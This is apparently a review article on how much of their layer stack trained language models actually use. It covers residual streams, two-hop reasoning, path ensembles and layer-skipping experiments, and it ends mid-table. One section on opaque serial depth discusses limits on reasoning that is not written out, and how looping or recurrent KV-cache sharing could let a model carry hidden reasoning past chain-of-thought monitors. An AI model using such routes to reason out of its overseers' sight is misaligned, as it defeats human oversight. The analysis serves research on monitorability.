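# Effective and nominal depth in trained language models

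## What a layer does and what nominal depth counts

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Almost all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed stack of layers that have the same structure but different learned weights. The number of layers is the model's nominal depth, written $L$. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta used in many experiments on this subject, has 80 layers.

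Effective depth is how much of its stack of layers a trained model uses. It can differ from nominal depth, the number of layers in the stack, because training adjusts the weights to make the whole stack predict text well, not to make each layer useful separately. An 80-layer model could build 80 results on top of one another, or it could do most of its work in some layers and use the rest for small corrections. Several kinds of experiment at least partly support the second possibility, but they measure different things and give different numbers for the same model.

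### The residual stream

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. An embedding table then maps each token to a vector, which has 8,192 numbers in Llama 3.1 70B. The model keeps one vector per token position, called the residual stream, and every layer updates it by adding another vector.

A layer has two parts, called sublayers. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Through attention, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

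Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the layer out as four equations:

$$a_l = \mathrm{SelfAttention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$
$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the two sublayers. Norm rescales each token's vector to a standard size. This is the pre-norm design: each sublayer normalises its own input and leaves the stream itself un-normalised. The quantity $a_l + m_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$ is the layer update. If one numbers the layers from 0, the stream at the top of the stack is just the embedding plus all the updates:

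$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

The model's output head multiplies the normalised $h_L$ by a matrix with one column per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run from embedding to prediction.

Because each layer adds its update to the stream, a layer can erase something only by adding its opposite. An early update reaches the output head both directly and through later layers, so a deep stack also contains many short paths from input to output. Experimenters can skip a layer because the next one still receives a vector of the right shape.

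### Steps that have to wait

Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The team traced the computation through features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and then suppressed groups of them. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but had little effect on a group the team labelled "say a capital", while suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". Both "Texas" and "say a capital" fed into "say Austin", and when the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

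Neither "Texas" nor "say a capital" depends on the other, so they can share a layer or come in either order. "Say Austin" depends on both, so it must come after them. A computation that needs the result of an earlier one is a serial step. The example contains three computations but a chain of only two serial steps, and the number of layers limits the length of that chain. The example shows only that such a chain exists. A shortcut from Dallas to Austin ran alongside the two-step route, and Lindsey and colleagues found that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

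The ordering follows from the equations. Every part of the attention sublayer in layer $l$ receives the same $h_l$, and every neuron of the MLP receives the same $\hat{h}_l$, so no part can use what another part of the same sublayer is computing. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) illustrates the consequence with the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" Suppose the weights of layer 20 hold the fact that John Lennon performed the song, and the weights of layer 10 hold the fact that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Layer 10 has already run by the time "John Lennon" appears in the residual stream, so the model cannot chain the two facts even though it has both.

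Balesni and colleagues trained models on invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly but answered two-hop questions at chance level unless they wrote out the intermediate step. Misplaced facts alone should not lower accuracy this far, because if facts sat in random layers, about half of all pairs would fall in the right order, leaving accuracy near 50%. Forcing the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24 hardly changed accuracy. The right order is necessary, but the second lookup must also use the first one's result, which these models had apparently not learned to do. They succeeded when one of the two facts came from ordinary pretraining.

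Other work does find models that chain facts and sometimes run out of layers before they finish. In the experiments of *Hopping Too Late* (2024), lower layers resolved the first hop and upper layers the second. When the model failed, feeding a late internal state back into an early layer and rerunning the layers after it often produced the right answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar transition between hops at layer 5 of the model it examines. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that on four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer becomes decodable at the last token in an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity does at its own position. A step cannot run before its input exists, so the model probably reached some of those answers without using the intermediate entity, or the decoding detected the entity late. In either case, it is risky to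 assume that each hop has its own band of layers.

### Counting the stack

An 80-layer model runs 160 sublayers one after another, alternating between attention and MLP, so the longest chain of sublayers in one forward pass is 160. If each lookup takes an MLP sublayer, the pass can perform at most 80 lookups in a row.

A longer prompt lets the model do more work in parallel but adds no sequential steps, because information can move to a later position only by also moving up a layer. Suppose a result first appears in the output of layer 59, at the word "Dallas". Attention in layer 60 can carry it to any later position, but layers 0 to 59 at those positions cannot use it, because their inputs come from lower in the stack.

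When the model produces a token, that token enters at the bottom of the stack at the next position, making a result from layer 79 available to layer 0. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, stress that this is the only route from late layers back to early ones in a standard transformer. An 80-layer model that writes 100 tokens of reasoning (a chain of thought) can run a computation through as many as 8,000 layers. But each token carries much less information than the final layer's state, which it replaces. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, put the state at roughly 100,000 bits and the token at about 17.

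The two sources of serial steps multiply. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that takes two hops per written step could reason twice as deep as one that takes a single hop, for the same length of text. In practice, developers have mostly lengthened the text. According to data that Vegesna and Dahal take from the research group Epoch AI, frontier models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier, while the amount of written reasoning has grown 10,000-fold.

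### Opaque serial depth

Layers are an awkward unit for a limit on serial computation. Should a normalisation count as a layer? Is attention deeper than a single matrix multiplication? Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, avoid these questions by borrowing circuit depth from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a function down into simple gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to an output. The depth of a network $f_\theta$ is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

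$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits of a size polynomial in the number of parameters and $P$ over the paths in each. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which could compute anything at small depth. A gate may combine two numbers, by addition for example, or apply a function to one number. Gates that work side by side add nothing to the depth.

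Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation between one point that a person can read and the next. These points are normally the input and output tokens. For a model that reasons in ordinary text, the opaque serial depth is therefore the depth of a single forward pass, however long the text.

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute an upper bound from the circuit that the architecture already describes. The cost lies mostly in sums. A gate takes two numbers at a time, so adding up $n$ numbers takes a tree of $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ levels. In Google's Gemma 3 1B, 22 of the 26 layers restrict attention to a window of 512 tokens and cost 169 levels each. The other four attend to the whole context of $T$ tokens and cost $151 + 2\log_2 T$. With 48 more levels for the embedding, the final normalisation and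 the output head, the total is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, or 4,490 at the maximum context. The same calculation for the rest of the family gives:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Bound per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

Within one family of standard transformers, then, the more rigorous measure is close to the layer count times a constant.

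The bound depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for a model that produces text by refining many tokens over repeated passes. The bound is 608,016 if the model's intermediate states are treated as unreadable, but falls to 23,571 if they count as readable, close to the 21,235 of the comparable Gemma 4 model.

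Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have proposed a rule for settling such cases. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count a point in the computation as readable if it is "natural-language-rooted". Its outputs must have got their meaning from pretraining on human-understandable material, which can be text, code or images. Since then, the developers must not have enlarged the set of possible outputs or changed the model so that it treats them as another type of data. Training must also not send gradients back through the point. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not disqualify a chain of thought, even one that has become illegible. This is a real weakness if the aim is to know what people can read, but Sheffield and colleagues accept it so that a developer can determine the opaque serial depth before training.

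They call the resulting measure NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. Their gates are more permissive: any function from two 32-bit values to one, in a circuit of at most $10^{26}$ gates. For a standard transformer of width $d$ and sequence length $S$, they put the cost of one layer at roughly

$$17 + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$$

levels, and the NLS depth of the whole model at $L$ times that. For Gemma 3 1B the approximation comes to 1,976, and their detailed count to 1,954. The Google DeepMind bound for the same model is more than twice as large, so figures are comparable only within one convention. For Llama 3.1 70B, with a context of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives $80 \cdot (17 + 17 + 52) = 6{,}880$. One more layer adds 86 to that figure. Doubling the width adds only 4 per layer.

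This is why Sheffield and colleagues find a strong correlation between NLS depth and layer count across open-weight models. Kimi-K3 is an exception, with more depth per layer because its form of attention takes more serial steps. Another is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which runs a long iterative normalisation twice in each of its 61 layers, adding 12,200 levels. Each normalisation handles just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, and Sheffield and colleagues regard the high score as a flaw in their definition.

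NLS depth has grown slowly in open models, roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters (those used to process a given token). With training compute increasing fivefold a year, this implies that depth grows about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000.

Looping, in which a model runs the same block of layers several times within one forward pass, could break that trend without adding layers. Running the whole stack $k$ times multiplies the depth by $k$. OpenAI reportedly uses looping in part of its Astra model (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). The company's chief scientist said the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for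 CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes looped models in which the early loops at one token can use what the late loops stored at the previous token. Depth then has no fixed limit because the chain of computation grows with the length of the text, and the model can carry reasoning from one token to the next without writing it out.

### Room and use

All these figures are upper limits set by the architecture, so a copy of Gemma 3 1B with random weights would get the same 4,490 as the trained model. A trained model can stay far below its limit. *Physics of Language Models* tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, on questions about birth years that had to be answered by way of a second person. Most of the models did little better than random guessing when they had to answer directly. They were unlikely to have failed for lack of layers, since a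 deep stack has room for two lookups.

Csordás and colleagues put the open question this way: do deeper models combine more intermediate results into computations that a shallow model could not perform, or do they spread the same kind of computation over more layers? Researchers have gone at it with these measures and comparisons:

- Path length: how many layers lie on the routes through the stack that carry most of the training signal.
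- Skipping, swapping and parallel running: how much the output suffers when layers drop out, change places or run side by side.
- Pruning: how many layers engineers can delete for good, and which abilities go with them.
- Size and similarity of updates: how far each layer moves the residual stream, and in which direction.
- Readability of the prediction: the layer from which the output head would already give roughly the final answer.
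- Stages of inference: which neighbouring layers share one kind of work.
- Dependence between layers: how much a later layer's update changes when an earlier one is missing.
- Adaptive depth use: whether inputs that need more serial steps draw on more layers.
- Shallow against deep models: whether the additional layers take new steps, take finer ones or average over similar ones.

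## Path length: residual networks as collections of short paths

The oldest of these measures comes from image recognition. A residual network, or ResNet, classifies images with a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running signal, as transformer layers do. This design let researchers train networks of more than 100 layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (*Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, 2016) trained one with 1,001 layers. It misclassified only 4.62% of test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and they credited their results to greater depth.

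Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, offered a different explanation, in which a residual network is a collection of many chains of blocks of different lengths and training works almost entirely through the short ones.

### Eight paths through three blocks

Block $i$ takes the signal $y_{i-1}$ and adds $f_i(y_{i-1})$ to it. For three blocks, repeated substitution gives

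$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big)$$

At each block the signal can go through $f_i$ or around it, which makes $2^3 = 8$ routes from input to output. They are easiest to see if every block simply multiplies its input by a matrix $A_i$:

$$y_3 = (I + A_3)(I + A_2)(I + A_1)\,y_0$$
$$= (I + A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_2A_1 + A_3A_1 + A_3A_2 + A_3A_2A_1)\,y_0$$

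In a network of three residual blocks, one path skips every block, three pass through one block, three pass through two, and one passes through all three. A network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, of which $\binom{n}{k}$ have length $k$. The lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution with mean $n/2$.

Veit and colleagues worked mainly with a 110-layer network that has 54 blocks of two layers each. More than 95% of its paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. A network without skip connections has only one path, which passes through every layer.

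### Deleting and reordering blocks

The team removed blocks from the trained residual network without retraining it. Deleting a block made no noticeable difference to accuracy, except at the few blocks that reduce the resolution of the image, where accuracy fell modestly. A 200-layer residual network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, gave similar results. By comparison, deleting any single layer from a 15-layer VGG, an older kind of image network without skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance.

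Every block lies on half of all paths, so deleting one block removes half of them. Error rose smoothly with the number of blocks deleted, from about 6% for an intact network to around 20% after ten deletions and much higher after twenty. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised error smoothly, although it put some late processing before early processing and created paths that had never existed in training.

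Deleting blocks removes a larger share of long paths than of short ones. Removing $d$ of $n$ blocks leaves a fraction $\binom{n-d}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$ of the paths of length $k$. With ten of 54 blocks removed, 34% of the paths of length 5 remain, compared with 1.5% of those of length 17 and 0.04% of those of length 27. A network that still classifies most images correctly after these deletions probably does not depend much on its long paths. Part of the result has a simpler explanation, though, because a block that changes the signal only slightly can be removed without much harm, regardless of the paths around it.

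### Where the gradient flows

A more direct test uses the gradient, the derivative of the training loss that tells the optimiser how to change each weight. It travels backwards through the network, and for gradients the path expansion is exact even when the blocks are nonlinear. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial y_0} = (I + J_n)\cdots(I + J_2)(I + J_1)$$

where $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f_i$ at the point that the forward pass reached. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term per path.

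Veit and colleagues ran a batch of images forward through the whole trained network and chose $k$ blocks at random. They then sent the gradient back through $f_i$ in those blocks and around it in all the others. After 1,000 such measurements for each length, they found that the size of the gradient arriving at the input fell roughly exponentially with $k$. Call the average size $g(k)$. The total contribution of all paths of length $k$ is then

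$$G(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, g(k)$$

Almost all of this total came from paths between 5 and 17 blocks long, which make up 0.45% of all paths. In this sense, effective depth is the length of the paths that carry most of the gradient, which is 10 to 34 layers for the 110-layer network.

The rate of exponential decay determines where the peak lies. If each block multiplies the gradient by $r$, $G(k)$ is proportional to $\binom{n}{k} r^k$, which is largest near $k = n\,r/(1+r)$. A peak between 11 and 12 blocks out of 54 implies that $r$ is about 0.27. With $r = 1$ the peak would be at 27 blocks, and with $r = 3$ at about 40. Effective depth by this measure therefore depends on the learned weights, so it can differ between two networks with the same architecture.

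To check that the long paths were not needed, the team trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images. This centred the path lengths on 11.5 blocks, similar to the lengths of the paths that had carried the gradient. The new network had an error of 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that training does not need the long paths. It does not show that chains of 11 or 12 blocks are enough, because every batch still went through 23 blocks in sequence. Dropping random blocks during training, called stochastic depth, is also known to reduce overfitting, which may have hidden some of the harm from the missing paths.

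$G(k)$ is also an imperfect measure of use because it adds up the sizes of gradients, which are vectors and can cancel. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) splits the gradient by path and keeps track of direction. In one block of a vision transformer, four paths carried similar amounts of gradient: around the block, through attention only, through the MLP only, and through both. The gradient through both strongly opposed those of the other three. In an 18-layer ResNet, by contrast, a single path through two successive sets of convolutions carried 90.6% of the gradient energy, so the longest path can dominate where only a few blocks remain.

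The other weakness is that $G(k)$ is an average over images. Suppose one image in a thousand needed a chain of 40 blocks. That chain would contribute little to the average gradient, yet the network would get the image wrong without it. A network can therefore have a short effective depth in this sense and still perform long serial computations on rare inputs.

### How far the word "ensemble" fits

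An ensemble, in the usual sense, is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Veit and colleagues acknowledged that residual networks are "not strict ensembles" and claimed only that they behave similarly.

The paths are not separate models, because a nonlinear block acts on the sum of its inputs rather than on each one separately. For example, if $y_0 = 1$, $f_1(y_0) = 2$ and $f_2(x) = x^2$, the second block receives $1 + 2 = 3$ and returns 9. Two independent paths would give $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. The remaining 4 comes from the two signals together and belongs to neither path. The paths also share weights, so changing one block of a 54-block network changes $2^{53}$ paths at once, and all the paths train jointly on the same loss.

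Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, worked out what the sum looks like for nonlinear blocks. They multiply each block's output by a scale factor $\lambda$ and expand:

$$R(z) = z + \lambda \sum_{i} F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(z)\,F_i(z) + O(\lambda^3)$$

The first sum applies each block directly to the original input. The second covers pairs of blocks, and each of its terms applies a linear approximation of the later block to the output of the earlier one, rather than the composition $F_j(F_i(z))$ expected from the picture of paths. Higher-order terms involve higher derivatives and are much harder to interpret.

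Dherin and Munn regard the formula as proof that adding depth enlarges an implicit ensemble, though they too call the analogy inexact because the paths share parameters. Another problem is that the formula is an expansion for small $\lambda$, and its higher-order terms need not be small in an ordinary residual network, where $\lambda = 1$.

The expansion does explain why deep residual networks need normalisation or scaling. The number of terms of order $k$ grows roughly as $n^k/k!$, so the output can explode as blocks are added. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, networks of 100 and 1,000 layers without normalisation could not train at $\lambda = 1$ but could at $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt{n}$. Adding layers helped little. With batch normalisation, which rescales signals using statistics from each batch, accuracy fell from 90.0% at 10 layers to 89.0% at 100 and 88.3% at 1,000, although the deepest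 network had only half as many channels.

Path lengths may also change during training. In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) treated the network's loss as a spin glass, a physics model of many randomly interacting magnets. They found that in very deep networks, the dominant paths have length $\beta/(1+\beta)$ times the depth. This is the expression for the gradient peak with $\beta$ in place of $r$. In a 100-layer network, the dominant paths are about 9 layers long for $\beta = 0.1$, 33 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 67 for $\beta = 2$.

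$\beta$ grows with the scale of the weights. At a common initialisation it is below 1, so the dominant paths are shorter than half the network. Littwin and Wolf argue that training then raises this scale, mostly through the multipliers in batch normalisation, and so lengthens the dominant paths. A residual network would then be easy to train at first, when it behaves like a shallow network, and would gain capacity later.

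The evidence for this is thin. The derivation assumes that the network reuses a limited set of weights, spread almost evenly over its connections, and Littwin and Wolf say this assumption does not hold. In their experiment, the multipliers rose in a 10-layer network that learned to tell 50 Gaussian clusters apart, but they did not measure path lengths there. The two findings can both be true, because Veit and colleagues measured a network after training, when its dominant paths, at about a fifth of its depth, could still have been longer than at the start.

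If short paths do most of the work, a shallow network with many parallel branches should match a deep one. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested this by putting several functions side by side in each block and adding up their outputs. The networks in each row below have about the same number of parameters:

| Shallow network | CIFAR-10 error | Deep network | CIFAR-10 error |
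|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 4 functions per block | 9.28% | 24 layers | 7.75% |
| 20 layers, 4 functions per block | 6.31% | 68 layers | 6.27% |
| 30 layers, 4 functions per block | 5.89% | 110 layers | 6.02% |

In a separate comparison, a 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42%, close to the 6.61% and 6.37% of two versions of the 110-layer network. An 8-layer network with 23 functions per block had a higher error of 7.37%, so there is a limit to how much depth branches can replace. Abdi and Nahavandi put this limit at about 20 layers for this dataset and block design.

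These results show that CIFAR-10 does not require 110 layers in sequence. They are weaker evidence of how a trained 110-layer network works, since a network can use a long computation for something that a shorter one could also do. Describing the shallow networks as ensembles is also questionable, because adding the outputs of parallel functions is roughly the same as making one block wider. The shallow networks can equally be described as trading depth for width.

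### The rival reading: repeated refinement

Why can a block still do its job when the blocks before it have disappeared? Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, point out that the ensemble account leaves this open. Their answer is that blocks within a stage, a run of blocks that work at the same resolution, all estimate the same features. The first block produces a rough estimate and the later ones improve it. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ is the value it is converging to, they require that

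$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_i^k - A_i\big] = 0$$

Each block's estimate is then correct on average, though possibly noisy. Deleting a block leaves the next one with a slightly worse estimate of the features it takes as input. Reordering blocks within a stage does limited harm for the same reason. The account also explains why deleting a resolution-changing block does the most harm, since a new level of representation begins there.

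Greff and colleagues tested the condition on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet. The average error was close to zero in the first three of four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. Neither result is decisive, because batch normalisation pushes the average update towards zero anyway, and if the last output of a stage is used in place of the unknown $A_i$, the spread would shrink even for a random walk as fewer steps remain.

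Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, made the idea more precise. Write $h_j$ for the signal entering block $j$ and $F_j$ for the block's output. If the outputs are small, a Taylor expansion of the loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

Training lowers the left side, so it tends to make each block's term in the sum negative. The block's output then points against the gradient, and the block acts like a small step of gradient descent on the signal. In trained networks, the cosine between a block's output and the gradient was negative for all blocks, and more so for the later ones. The alignment was still weak, with a cosine of about −0.1 at the end of the 110-layer network.

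Jastrzębski and colleagues also found that early and late blocks play different roles. In a network with constant resolution and width, the first few blocks changed the signal drastically, by up to twice its own size, and deleting the first block was catastrophic. Most later blocks changed the signal little, and their changes mainly affected images near the boundary between two classes. When the team ran the last block of the 110-layer network 20 extra times, with its output scaled down, accuracy on these borderline images rose from 43% to 53%. The test set contained only about 51 such images, so the gain was roughly five images.

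If the late blocks all performed the same refinement, they should be able to share one set of weights. Sharing them naively made the network overfit, because applying the same block repeatedly blew up the signal. With separate normalisation for each repetition, a 110-layer network with shared blocks reached an error of 6.62%, which was better than a 38-layer network with about as many parameters (6.99%) but worse than the unshared 110-layer network (6.13%). The late blocks therefore do similar but not identical work.

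Under both readings, most blocks build no new level of representation, but the readings differ on whether the blocks depend on one another. If the paths were independent, a late block would add much the same thing with or without the earlier ones. If a late block instead refines an estimate, it has to respond to the errors still left in it, so its output should change when an earlier block is removed. Experiments that remove one layer from a language model and measure the later updates can distinguish the two readings.

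### What carries over to transformers

The path counting carries over directly. The 160 sublayers of Llama 3.1 70B give $2^{160}$ paths, with an average length of 80 sublayers. The exact expansion of the gradient also holds if each sublayer's derivative includes the normalisation. Language models also tolerate the loss of single layers, and *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests the same cause, that training forms ensembles of shallow sub-networks that do not depend strongly on any one path. *The Information Pathways Hypothesis* (2023) similarly proposes that a random subset of the attention connections can be trained in place of the whole model, and that several such subsets can act as an ensemble.

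Attention increases the number of paths because each attention sublayer contains several heads that work in parallel. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, count $\binom{L}{l} H^l$ paths of length $l$ through $L$ attention layers with $H$ heads each. Six layers with two heads each give 729 paths in total, of which 12 have length one. The paths also interact, because the weights that a head gives to different positions depend on the whole input.

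Dong and colleagues proved that stacked attention without skip connections or MLPs rapidly makes all token positions alike, so a long path through attention alone carries little information. They then trained small six-layer models to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set, and tested paths of each length in isolation. Paths of length one reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer paths did little better than guessing. Their conclusion that transformers rely almost exclusively on short paths is too strong, because a long path that is useless alone could still correct the output of the short ones.

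The figure of 10 to 34 layers does not carry over to language models. It comes from one image classifier with 1.7 million parameters, and it depends on how much gradient each trained block passes on. Pre-norm transformers also normalise the whole residual stream before each sublayer, so removing one contribution rescales all the others. And they have no changes of resolution separating one stage of refinement from the next. The most similar image network is the one with constant resolution and width, in which the first blocks were indispensable.

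Another statistic called effective depth can also mislead. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compute it from how similar the stream is at different layers. For language models with at least 7 billion parameters, it lies between 1.15 and 2.30, although the models have 32 to 64 layers. This does not mean that two layers would be enough, because the stream keeps everything that earlier layers added, so its states resemble one another even if every update is new. Completely uncorrelated updates of equal size would still score below 2.

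## Skipping, swapping and parallel running of layers

Veit and colleagues deleted and reordered blocks in trained image networks. Researchers have since done the same to language models, and have also run several layers in parallel on the same input. All these tests keep the weights fixed and change only how the residual stream passes through the layers.

### What each test changes

Write $F_1(h)$ for the update that layer 1 computes from its input $h$, and $F_2$ for the update of layer 2, which comes next. Normally, the pair turns $h$ into

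$$h + F_1(h) + F_2\big(h + F_1(h)\big)$$

The tests replace this with:

| Test | Output of the pair |
|---|---|
| Skip layer 1 | $h + F_2(h)$ |
| Swap the layers | $h + F_2(h) + F_1\big(h + F_2(h)\big)$ |
| Run them in parallel | $h + F_1(h) + F_2(h)$ |

Skipping takes away layer 1's update and whatever later layers would have made of it, so it tests whether the rest of the model can manage without that layer. Swapping tests whether order matters. Both layers still run, but layer 2 has to work without layer 1's result, and layer 1 receives an input of a kind it never met in training. Parallel running changes only one thing, which is that layer 2 no longer receives layer 1's update. The output of the pair is then off by

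$$F_2\big(h + F_1(h)\big) - F_2(h)$$

Running layers 1 and 2 in parallel instead of in sequence doesn't change their combined output if layer 2 makes no use of layer 1, so parallel running is the most direct test for a serial step between them.

The difference can also be small because $F_1(h)$ is small next to $h$. *CQIL* (2024), an early method for running layers in parallel, relies on the finding that neighbouring layers receive increasingly similar inputs towards the top of a pre-norm model. But a small update can still contain the fact that determines an answer, so researchers have to measure the effect on the model's output.

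### The middle and the ends of the stack

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) skipped each of the 32 layers in turn in Pythia 6.9B, one of a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI trained for experiments of this kind. They found that only the first layer was crucial. Skipping any other layer raised perplexity by an amount they called nearly imperceptible. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 6 gives the correct token a geometric average probability of one in six.

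In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark ran a larger version of the experiment on four Pythia models and four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, using a million tokens of text. They skipped each layer and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, one at a time. Except when the change was near either end of the stack, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original top predictions. Without the first layer, the models spread their probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, and later layers cannot properly use a stream that lacks its output.

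Swapping the last two layers broke Pythia models, while GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. *ShortGPT* (2024) traces the importance of the last layer in Llama 2 7B to its MLP. Deleting the whole layer raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, while deleting only the MLP raised it to 12.35 and deleting only the attention raised it to 7.65. The final MLP seems to work as part of the output head.

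The sensitive region can be wider than one layer. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Alibaba's 36-layer Qwen3-8B collapsed when the skipped block included layers from both sides of layer 6. Skipping layers past layer 25 had roughly no effect on accuracy. These results come from one model and one benchmark.

If skipping a layer preserves 95% of a model's top predictions, one in twenty changes, and at 72%, more than one in four do. The average loss can still barely move, because many positions in a text have several reasonable continuations. These averages can also obscure rare inputs that need a long chain of computation, as the average gradient can in image networks. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that effects on particular kinds of token may average out.

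### Changing the order and cutting the connections

Lad and colleagues found that swapping two middle layers did less harm than skipping one of them. They took this as evidence that some operations commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered progressively larger blocks in the middle of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, leaving the beginning and end intact. Skipping the block did the most harm, reversing it did less, and running it in random order did the least. A random order leaves half of all pairs of layers in their original order on average, while a reversed one leaves none, so the ranking suggests that order matters somewhat. But since reversing the layers did less harm than skipping them, they contributed something useful even in reverse. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2, but Pythia 6.9B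 was less robust, especially to changes of order.

When Sun and colleagues ran the block in parallel, the model did better than with the block skipped but worse than with it reversed. This could partly reflect how they combined the layers. They averaged the outputs, which for $M$ layers gives

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} F_i(h)$$

With ten layers, each update shrinks to a tenth of its size. Feeding the result back through the same block a few times helped a lot, and the best number of repeats grew roughly in proportion to $M$. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only once others have given them the right input. A simpler explanation is that repeating the block restores the updates to roughly their full size.

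Parallel running failed on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, while scores on other benchmarks declined gradually. In one example, the altered model set up the right calculations for the price of three sets of clothes but calculated $42 \times 3$ as 142. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematics and reasoning depend more on layer order than tasks about everyday meaning do. That is plausible, but GSM8K is also fragile because the model has to write a long solution. If 30 tokens must all be right and each has a 0.97 probability of staying right after the change, the whole solution stays right only 40% of the time.

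González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, added the updates instead of averaging them. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 6.2 on their text. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised it to 9.1, and running layers 17 to 27 in parallel raised it to 9.3. In a milder version, they ran neighbouring layers in parallel pairs, with each pair passing its result to the next. Pairing layers 4 to 29 shortened the model from 32 steps to 19, with a perplexity of 9.1. Running layers in threes worked less well.

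A rise from 6.2 to 9.1 is not small, since it means that the correct token gets about a third less probability. With fewer pairs, however, the model lost almost nothing on benchmarks until a point where one of them suddenly fell. The table compares MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, with HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of an everyday scene:

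| Model | Layers in sequence | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
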